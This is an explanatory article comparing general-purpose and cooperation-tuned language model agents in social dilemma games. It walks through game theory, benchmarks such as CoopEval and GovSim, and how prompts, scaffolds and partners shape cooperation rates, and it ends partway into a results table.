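# LLM agents built for cooperation compared with general-purpose models in social dilemmas

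## Social dilemmas and the ways an agent is built

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does so. Economists and psychologists have long studied these situations as simple games, and researchers now run the same games with large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In the usual test, researchers take a general-purpose model, meaning a language model as its developer released it, and describe the rules in a paragraph or two. They then count how often the model cooperates and how often it defects, or takes the selfish option. When a model defects in such a test, the cause may be the model itself or the bare way in which the researchers used it.

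The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Both copies received the same persona, a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour. The copies cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written in plain prose and 23.0% of the time when it was written as four bullet points. The wording of the two texts also differs, so layout may not be the whole cause, but few readers comparing them would predict a gap of 75 points. With 30 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 62 to 88 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The same change reduced cooperation by about 78 points in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5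 and about 36 in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but barely affected DeepSeek V3.2.

If an incidental change can have this much effect, a deliberate one might have more. This is why purpose-built agents are of interest. They are models given surrounding code and instructions, further training, or both, to improve how they cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of released models, lists such agents among the things still to test.

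### Three games

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use, it looks like this (A's points come first, then B's):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the game lasts a single round. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A one more point either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating. B faces the same payoffs, so two players who reason correctly get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The same happens with any payoffs in the same order. A can work this out without knowing anything about B, and even a perfect forecast of B's move would not change A's choice.

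A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player has an endowment and decides whether to put it into a common pool; the organiser multiplies the pool and divides it equally among everyone, contributors or not. With three players, one point each and a multiplier of 1.5, a contributed point grows to 1.5 and returns 0.5 to each player, so the contributor loses half a point whatever the others do. If all three contribute, each finishes with 1.5 points, against 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider finishes with 2 points and a lone contributor with 0.5. The multiplier has to be above 1, or the group would gain nothing from contributions, and below the number of players, or contributors would get back at least what they put in.

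In a common-pool resource game, players draw on a shared resource that wears down with use, such as a fishery or a pasture. The classic case is Garrett Hardin's 1968 "tragedy of the commons", in which herdsmen share open grazing land. With four herdsmen, one more cow might earn its owner 10 but do 16 worth of damage to the grass, a loss all four share equally. The owner gains 10 and loses 4, so he adds the cow. The other three lose 12 between them, and the group is 6 worse off.

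This game differs from the public goods game in ways that affect how cooperation should be scored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the temptation to overgraze grows as others hold back, because a healthier pasture is worth more to whoever uses it, whereas the free-rider's advantage in the public goods game stays constant. Total restraint is not ideal either, since nobody benefits from an unused pasture. A sensible score for cooperation therefore measures whether the players sustain the resource while using it, since counting how often they abstain would reward waste.

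### When repetition makes cooperation pay

The argument for defection changes once the same players expect to meet again. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Let the partner play the harshest possible strategy, known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect forever. A player who cooperates throughout can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

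A player who defects now collects 3 at once. After that the partner always defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and each further round brings 1:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

Defection gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so it no longer raises the player's expected total once the player expects at least one later round, which happens at δ = 1/2. At δ = 0.8 the player expects four more rounds and would give up four points to gain one. John Nash described the grim strategy in comments on a draft of the first experimental report on the game, published in 1952. He noted that it is an equilibrium when play has no fixed end, meaning that neither player would gain by switching alone.

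The threshold shows that cooperation can be rational, but not that rational players will cooperate. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, and a player who expects the other to always defect has no reason to cooperate first. The uncertain ending also matters, because if both players know which round is last, they have no future cooperation to protect and should defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

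Ye and colleagues told their models that the game would last ten rounds. The textbook answer for a game of known length is to defect in every round, so the bullet-point copies, at 23%, came closer to it than the prose copies, at 98%. People also depart from the textbook answer. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in 1950, the pair did not defect in every round.

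Repetition is an example of a cooperation mechanism, a change to the rules of a game that puts cooperation in the players' interest. The alternative is to change the players themselves.

### The layers of an agent

Developers can change a language model agent's model, scaffold and goal separately. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning is further training that changes those weights, using either examples of good behaviour or rewards for good outcomes. To reduce costs, trainers often leave the original weights fixed and train only a small added set, called a LoRA adapter. The scaffold consists of the prompts, memory, procedures and code that determine what the model reads and what happens to its answer. The goal stated in the prompt is part of the scaffold, but it deserves separate treatment because it determines what counts as a good move.

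In a hypothetical example, an agent and a partner play the repeated game above, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Both cooperate in round one, but the partner defects in round two. Each layer could change what the agent does in round three.

Suppose the released model, when prompted with the rules and history of a game, tends to answer a defection with a defection. Its developers then fine-tune it on games in which players forgave a first defection and both did well afterwards. Given the same prompt, the fine-tuned agent cooperates.

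A scaffold could produce the same switch without changing the model's weights. The code might ask the model to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure, called Social Chain-of-Thought. If the model predicts that the partner will return to cooperation, it may decide that the relationship is worth repairing. The code might instead leave out the history of earlier moves, so the model would not know that the partner had defected. That agent might look forgiving, but it could not protect itself against a partner who defects every time.

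Changing an agent's goal is the most fundamental change, because it can remove the dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own total points, which makes defection the right choice in a single round. If the model is instead told to maximise the two players' combined points, cooperation is better whatever the other player does. Against a cooperating partner, cooperation yields a combined 4 points and defection 3. Against a defecting partner, cooperation yields 3 and defection 2. Selfish moves in a single-round test with a stated selfish goal therefore mostly show that the model can read a payoff table and follow an instruction. They don't show how it would act for a user who wanted something else.

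Even tests of a bare model need some added code and a prompt. Ye and colleagues used code to turn each reply into a move, and it recorded a defection when it could not read a reply even after a retry. Describing the options as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, instead of using the standard labels, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation with its copy by 19 points but made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. Presenting the history of play in a different form changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points. It is therefore hard to predict which layer will matter for a given model, and an experiment that changes several at once cannot show which one caused the effect.

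### Partners, and what a cooperation rate hides

An agent's score depends on its partner as well as on how the agent is built. Three simple strategies show this. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and an unconditional defector always defects. Tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It is the standard example of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with a partner for as long as the partner does.

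Let each of them play five rounds against each strategy, including its own copy, with the payoffs used above.

| Agent | Points against unconditional cooperator | Points against unconditional defector | Points against tit-for-tat | Total | Share of moves that cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| Unconditional defector | 15 | 5 | 7 | 27 | 0% |
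| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 73% |

The unconditional cooperator has the highest cooperation rate but the fewest points, because it keeps cooperating with a partner who takes 3 from it every round. Tit-for-tat loses one round to the defector, then stops cooperating with it. Its cooperation rate is lower only because of that match, where refusing to cooperate was sensible. We therefore can't tell from a high cooperation rate alone whether an agent is good at sustaining a relationship or is gullible.

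The totals are also misleading in a different way, because they depend on which partners are in the pool. The defector has the highest total, 27, only because one of the partners is an unconditional cooperator it can exploit. If a second tit-for-tat player replaces that partner, the defector's total drops to 19, below the unconditional cooperator's 20 and tit-for-tat's 24, even though none of the agents being compared has changed.

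Exploitability is how much another party can gain at an agent's expense by not cooperating. Over five rounds, a partner who switches from steady cooperation to steady defection against the unconditional cooperator raises its own score from 10 points to 15 and lowers its victim's from 10 to 0. Against tit-for-tat, the same switch lowers the partner's score by 3 points. The most anyone can gain by exploiting tit-for-tat is one point, by defecting in the last round, when it can no longer respond. Nobody can exploit the unconditional defector, but two of them earn only 5 points each, where two cooperators would earn 10. An agent can therefore be safe from exploitation and still be useless as a partner, so "cooperates better" has to mean both reaching outcomes that are good for everyone and resisting exploitation.

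Tit-for-tat is vulnerable to accidental defections. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, the first copies it back, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 1.5 points a round, instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. This is a practical concern for language models, because code that records an unreadable reply as a defection can introduce such a mistake.

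Most of these differences don't show up in self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. The unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat each cooperate in every round and score 10 points. Cross-play, in which different agents play with one another, can distinguish them if the pool includes partners who defect. No pool is neutral, though, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that a score in games of this kind only has meaning relative to some population of partners.

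Self-play hid a large difference in the GPT-5.2 experiment too. Ye and colleagues also wrote the persona as a small table, and in self-play its cooperation rate was only 1.2 points away from that of the plain prose version. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed partners (tit-for-tat, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a random player), the same two versions differed by 59 points on average. The gap between the prose and bullet-point versions was instead larger in self-play, at 75 points, than against the fixed partners, at 27.

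## How general-purpose models behave in dilemma benchmarks

CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested models in four social dilemmas, first as single-round games and then under several cooperation mechanisms. To deal with the problem of choosing partners, the researchers had every model play every other model and copies of itself. All the models were general-purpose, so the results are a natural baseline for purpose-built agents, though how good a baseline depends on what the researchers told the models to aim for.

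### The design of CoopEval

The pool had six members: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its much older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Alibaba's small Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two configurations, with reasoning on and off. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers also asked every configuration except the non-reasoning Gemini to think step by step, so GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B wrote out some working too.

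Two of the games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, with the same payoffs as in the examples above. The trust game has an investor and a business owner. The investor has already handed over $1 of a $5 stake and decides whether to hand over the other $4. The owner quadruples the money received and decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally. If the investor hands over the full stake, each player ends with $10 if the owner shares, but the investor gets nothing and the owner gets $20 if the owner keeps everything. The owner earns more by keeping the money whatever the investor does, so an investor who realizes this should keep the remaining $4, and both end with $4.

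In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers at 5 earn 5 each, but either could undercut to 4 and earn 6. Undercutting by 1 also earns more at 4 and at 3, so sellers who keep reasoning this way both name 2. Reaching that answer takes several steps of reasoning about the other player, whereas the prisoner's dilemma takes only one comparison of payoffs.

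To discourage models from reciting a memorised answer, the prompts left out the names of the games and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on. In a sample response published by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash still identifies the prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs alone. Each model gave a percentage for each action, and the researchers' code picked a move at random with those probabilities.

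The researchers ran every match-up three times, producing 8,586 decisions per model and more than 50,000 in total. They acknowledge that three runs are too few to say much about any one pairing, so the averages are more reliable than the individual results.

Because the games pay different amounts, Tewolde and colleagues converted the results to a common scale:

score = (points earned − points if all defect) / (points if all cooperate − points if all defect)

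A model scores 0 if it earns as many points as it would if everyone defected, and 1 if it earns as many as it would if everyone cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, those outcomes give 1 and 2 points, so an average of 1.77 points becomes a score of 0.77. The scale measures points earned, not how often a model cooperates, so a model can score below 0 if others exploit it and above 1 if it exploits them.

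### Playing for points

Without any mechanism, the six configurations averaged 0.072. Five of them almost always defected. The sixth, GPT-4o, chose the cooperative option about half the time, although in the public goods game it kept its point in roughly 80% of cases.

GPT-4o probably accounts for most of the cooperation measured in the pool. If the other five models always defected in the prisoner's dilemma and GPT-4o cooperated half the time, each of the five would earn 1 point against a fellow defector and an average of 2 against GPT-4o, or 1.17 across all six partners. GPT-4o would average 0.67. The pool would average 1.08, close to the actual 1.10.

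GPT-4o's cooperation does not look much like generosity, either. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it identified the dominant action but still submitted a random mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a pattern, but it only lowers a player's score in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o scored −0.132, worse than if everyone had defected.

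The prompt told every model to maximise its own total points, so the score of 0.072 measures how the models play when given a selfish goal, not a fixed disposition to be selfish. A score near 1 would have meant that the models had misunderstood the game or had put some other value ahead of their instructions.

Tewolde and colleagues had good reason to give this instruction, since they wanted to know which rules produce cooperation even among selfish players.

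The selfish objective in GPT-5.2's prompt complicates comparisons with purpose-built agents. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model until it cooperates in half of its single-round games, then compares it with GPT-5.2, which cooperates in almost none. If the developer's prompt omits the selfish objective, removing that one sentence from GPT-5.2's prompt might have closed part of the gap. If the developer's prompt includes it, the fine-tuned agent is overriding its instructions half the time, which some users would consider a fault. A fair comparison would give both agents the same goal and report what it was.

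The baseline is still informative about one realistic case, because people will deploy agents with instructions such as "get me the best price". Models that follow a selfish instruction this consistently will probably follow that one too.

### Changing the rules

The same selfish models behaved very differently once the rules made cooperation pay. Tewolde and colleagues tried four families of mechanism.

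With repetition, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round and could see the previous three rounds. With reputation, the game also continued, but each player met a new partner every round and saw a record of that partner's earlier behaviour. The simpler record covered only the partner's own past games. The fuller one added the histories of the partner's past opponents, which in principle let a player tell whether the partner had defected against a cooperator or against another defector.

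Mediation lets a third party move for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players can read in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is for the mediator to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting independently earns 1. If the other player does not delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating.

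Contracts attach payments to actions and take effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a contract gives anyone who cooperates 2 points from the other player. If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 2, because the two payments cancel, and defecting yields 3 − 2 = 1. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting yields 1. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action. The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and all the players voted on which to use.

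This table gives the average score of the six configurations under each set of rules. The last column comes directly from Tewolde and colleagues, and the other columns are their average points for each game, converted to the same scale.

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
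| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between selfish players in equilibrium. Defection by everyone is also an equilibrium, so the proof does not show how often players will fully cooperate. In practice, the best and worst mechanisms differed by almost 0.6.

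Repetition averaged 0.587 across four games, working well in two and mostly failing in the other two. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before any other player had defected. A benchmark that used only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as many do, would have made these models look much more cooperative than they were.

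Reputation worked poorly because the models hardly rewarded good behaviour by strangers. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. This removes much of the incentive to keep a clean record.

The evidence is weak for Tewolde and colleagues' suggestion that the fuller record does more harm than good. The uncertainty ranges around 0.321 and 0.227 overlap widely, and when the researchers varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the simpler version did better in three settings and worse in two.

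Contracts had the highest average but produced the clearest case of exploitation. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation yields. Contracts can transfer points between players, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Claude's figure is very uncertain (±0.62), but it shows how a group can do well on average while one member loses points to the others.

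### What happens when losing models disappear

People who choose agents will tend to drop the ones that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues modelled this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. They start with a population in which each of the six configurations has an equal share. At every step they calculate what each configuration would earn against the current mix, using the results of the match-ups already played, and then update the shares:

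new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × points)

The shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, GPT-4o earns about 0.45 points less than the others, so its share shrinks by roughly 4% relative to theirs at each step. After 1,000 steps, its share is almost zero.

With no mechanism, this selection lowered the average score from 0.072 to 0.021, and the remaining score came entirely from the trust game. Selection raised the score under three mechanisms, to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. There is no score for reputation, because the method needs a fixed result for each pairing and partners change every round.

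When a game is repeated, defectors run out of partners to exploit, while models that consistently cooperate meet each other more often and earn more as their share of the population grows. In the repeated public goods game, average earnings rose from 1.17 points to 1.50, the maximum for a group.

The rise from 0.587 to 0.992 comes wholly from changing which models are in the pool, since none of them learned anything. The calculation also had only six candidates to select from, none of them built to exploit the others. An agent trained to exploit trusting partners might have survived, and a population that began with mostly defectors might have produced a different result.

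### Public goods with rewards and punishments

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a setting with no stated goal. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent who gave it.

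Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups, one with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent either rewarded the recipient with 1 token or punished them by taking away 3. Economists call this costly sanctioning. It adds a second dilemma because everyone benefits when free-riders reform, but whoever punishes them bears the cost. The agents could not communicate, and the researchers shuffled their labels every round, so no agent could build a relationship with a particular partner.

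The prompt described the rules without telling the agents what to aim for. However, a model could easily have inferred that it was supposed to collect tokens, because the prompt showed each agent its running total and a record of past rounds that included its rank, and asked for "the best strategy".

With the extra tokens included, an agent earns 52 per round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count an agent as free-riding when it contributes 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

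| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings per round | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
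| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

All four non-reasoning models contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly exceeded the 18.3 tokens that people gave in the 2006 experiment on which the researchers based their game. Contributions in o1-mini groups fell toward zero over time. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini settled near 10 tokens and stayed there whatever happened, as if following a fixed rule.

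Groups that contributed more did not always earn more. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less per round, and o3-mini at high effort ended below the 40 tokens that a group of complete free-riders would have had. Punishment explains the difference. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment removes 4 tokens from the group, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so a group can lose more by enforcing cooperation than it gains from cooperating. GPT-4o's groups earned the most and hardly punished.

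People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Rewards were enough in these groups, but each group consisted of copies of one model, so the results can't show whether mostly rewarding others would protect a group against a determined free-rider.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked their result by changing the multiplier, the cost and strength of punishment, the endowment and the wording of the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B always contributed at least 86% of its tokens, while o1-mini contributed at most half. They ran these checks on only those two models, once per variation. In the main experiment, they also ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each because of cost.

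### Dilemmas with a moral story

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) also gave its models no explicit goal, but it added a reason to cooperate. The researchers adapted the code of GovSim, an earlier simulation of shared resources, to run two-player prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. Each game had a neutral version and three moral versions. In the first moral version, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, rival AI companies can gain users by violating privacy. In the third, two manufacturers choose between a cheap, polluting process and a clean one.

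Each model faced one opponent that always cooperated and one that always defected. In half the configurations, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. The figures are each model's cooperation rate, or the share of its endowment it contributed, averaged over all these conditions.

| Model | Reasoning model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.8% | 76.3% |
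| GPT-4o | No | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The models in the neutral column were not told to maximise their own payoff, but they still cooperated no more than about a third of the time. Leaving out the selfish instruction is evidently not enough to produce cooperation. However, neither opponent ever reacted to what the model did, so repetition gave the model no reason to cooperate, and a model that detected this could defect at no risk.

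The moral stories raised cooperation in every model, by as much as 48 points for GPT-4o. Models cooperated most when defecting would have harmed their own business partner, and least when it would have harmed users' privacy. The threat of early elimination reduced cooperation in every model.

Backmann and colleagues call this measure a morality score, but a high value also implies that a model is easy to exploit. Half of the games were against an opponent that always defected. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate throughout with the cooperator and only once with the defector, so it would score a little over 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3%, so it must have cooperated with the defector more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to conditional cooperation, matching its opponent's previous move about 76% of the time, more than any other model. If models are judged on cooperating without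 being exploited, the case for ranking it first is stronger than the case for GPT-4o-mini.

### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate where older kinds of model succeed. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single-round games with or without reasoning. In Backmann and colleagues' tests under the moral stories, the three reasoning models cooperated 23% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the six other models. However, the reasoning model o3-mini cooperated twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

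Averages like these compare models that differ in much more than reasoning. All the reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* came from OpenAI, for example, and the most cooperative model came from Meta. Varying reasoning within a single model is more informative, and the few such comparisons give little support to the idea that reasoning itself reduces cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o3-mini contributed 9.3, 11.1 and then 12.6 tokens as its reasoning effort increased, although the last figure comes from a single, erratic run. In CoopEval, turning on reasoning changed Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.133 to 0.085 without a mechanism, from 0.650 to 0.627 with repetition and from 0.853 to 0.868 with mediation. These differences are all small compared with their uncertainty.

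The stated goal probably explains part of the disagreement. When a prompt tells a model to maximise its own points in a single round, even a brief look at the payoffs leads to defection, so further reasoning cannot lower cooperation. When the prompt states no goal, the model has to work out what to aim for. Longer deliberation might then lead it to treat the situation as a payoff problem, whereas a quicker answer would have followed the norm of contributing one's share. The agents' written explanations fit this account. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, models in the increasingly cooperative groups gave a cooperative argument for 92% of their contributions, compared with 28% for o1-mini. This evidence is only suggestive, because written explanations may not reflect what produced a choice.

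Tewolde and colleagues suggest another possibility, that developers now train all their models, including those sold as non-reasoning, on text produced by reasoning models. If so, the non-reasoning models of late 2025 had already learned the behavior that set o1-mini apart a year earlier, and the labels "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" no longer separate different kinds of system.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both the reasoning and the goal for one model in one game. None of the three studies did this. Each handled goals the same way throughout, so they also can't show how much the selfish instruction matters.

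GPT-4o appears in all three, and its results give some idea of how much the setting matters. It contributed 69% of its tokens when it played with copies of itself and could reward them. Against fixed opponents, it cooperated 20% of the time when the games were presented neutrally and 68% of the time when the same games had a moral story. In CoopEval's single-round public goods game, where it was told to maximise its own points, it contributed about 20% of the time. The researchers did not all use the same release of GPT-4o, but this seems unlikely to explain differences of nearly 50 percentage points.

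Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments between January and March 2025, and by October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released successors to all of their models tested in the three studies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The successors may not behave in the same way. Under identical instructions in CoopEval, GPT-4o randomised between cooperating and defecting, whereas GPT-5.2 almost always defected.

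## Adding instructions, protocols and memory to an unchanged model

Changing an agent's scaffold takes little work and doesn't require access to the model's weights. It is also simple to test, because researchers can run the same model in the same game with and without the addition. The results vary widely. In a simulated fishery, adding one sentence made the fish stock last months longer. Giving agents a longer memory, which most developers would regard as an improvement, often made cooperation collapse.

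### One sentence in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running the same model share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, find out what everyone caught, and then talk freely. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently.

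If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, the stock next month is 2(h − x). The stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the group can safely catch up to half of it. From a full lake that means 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and in the third month the lake holds less than the 60 tons the agents try to catch.

Each agent is tempted to overfish, just as each herder on Hardin's pasture is tempted to overgraze, but they all catch far more if everyone holds back. Five agents who fish sustainably for a year get 120 tons each, compared with 20 tons each if they empty the lake in the first month.

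Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake. The researchers ran each model five times in the fishery and five times in each of two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. Groups running GPT-4o lasted the full twelve months in 8 of the 15 runs, the most of any model. Groups running Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Groups running the other models never lasted the year, and those running Llama-3-70B used up the whole resource in the first month of every run.

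These figures are out of date, since the models are from 2023 and early 2024. Backmann and colleagues' later tests used GovSim's code but not its shared resources, so they don't provide newer survival rates.

All these agents already had a scaffold with a memory and separate stages for fishing and discussion. To test whether the discussion mattered, Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Overuse of the resource rose by about 22%. In most of the conversations, the agents had agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable level, and without that agreement each had to guess what the others would do.

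The researchers then tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" In one line added to each agent's memory, they told it that the shared resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which the code filled in. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units, about a quarter of the 120 available.

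That is a large effect for one sentence, but the sentence both makes the agent think about everyone acting alike and gives it the answer to a calculation that many of these models got wrong. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues asked each model to calculate the sustainable catch, assuming that everyone took the same amount. Accuracy on this test accounted for 76% of the variation in survival time between models, so the added sentence may have helped mainly by supplying the number. A control prompt that gave the number without the moral framing would help settle this. If the number is what matters, a model that can already calculate it would gain much less from the sentence.

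The fishery also gives some evidence about exploitation. In another experiment with GPT-4o, four agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a fifth joined. The newcomer had not seen the earlier play and was prompted to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The survival rate was 33%, compared with 53% in the ordinary game, and the average catch fell from 66 units to 35. The catch was also shared less equally. The original four had almost no way to influence the newcomer except by talking to it, though in one successful run they persuaded it to take less.

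These groups did not have the universalization line. It might have helped the four explain the limit to the newcomer. But the line describes what happens if everyone overfishes, not how to respond when one agent does, so it might also have made them hold back while the newcomer took the fish they left.

### Guessing a partner's strategy

GovSim's agents could ask one another about their plans, but in many dilemmas an agent has to infer a partner's plans from behaviour. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a scaffold for doing this. Its central part is a theory-of-mind module. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and strategies to others.

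The agent, which runs on GPT-4, moves around a small grid world and can see only the squares near it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, it collects tokens that stand for cooperation or defection and then meets its partner. What the two have collected determines their payoffs. They meet many times in an episode, and the theory-of-mind module works through the same loop each time:

1. The code gives the model a record of past meetings and asks for a hypothesis about the partner's strategy, in plain language. The prompt includes the best earlier hypotheses, so the model can refine them.
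2. For the new hypothesis and up to five of the best old ones, the model predicts what the partner will play next.
3. After the meeting, the code compares each prediction with what happened and updates the score of each hypothesis.
4. The model writes a plan based on the best hypothesis. A further prompt turns the plan into smaller goals, and ordinary pathfinding code moves the agent around the grid.

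The score follows a rule from the psychology of learning:

new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a score reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated and stops generating alternatives until the score drops below 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at 0 and keeps making correct predictions goes to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it needs four in a row to be validated. A single mistake then lowers its score to 0.23. Even a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.40 after one mistake, so the agent reconsiders quickly when a partner changes strategy, but an unpredictable partner makes it repeatedly return to generating alternatives. A hypothesis that is right with probability p averages 2p − 1 in the long run, so it has to be right 85% of the time to average 0.7.

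A language model can't play this game on its own, because something has to turn its text into movement. Cross and colleagues therefore compared their agent with other scaffolds running on the same model. The most useful comparison is with PlanReAct, which has the same prompts and movement code but plans without the theory-of-mind module. ReAct is simpler and alternates between written reasoning and action. OPRE is a reinforcement learning agent, not a language model, and learned to play by trial and error with rewards. The table gives the average reward over five episodes with each kind of partner.

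| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
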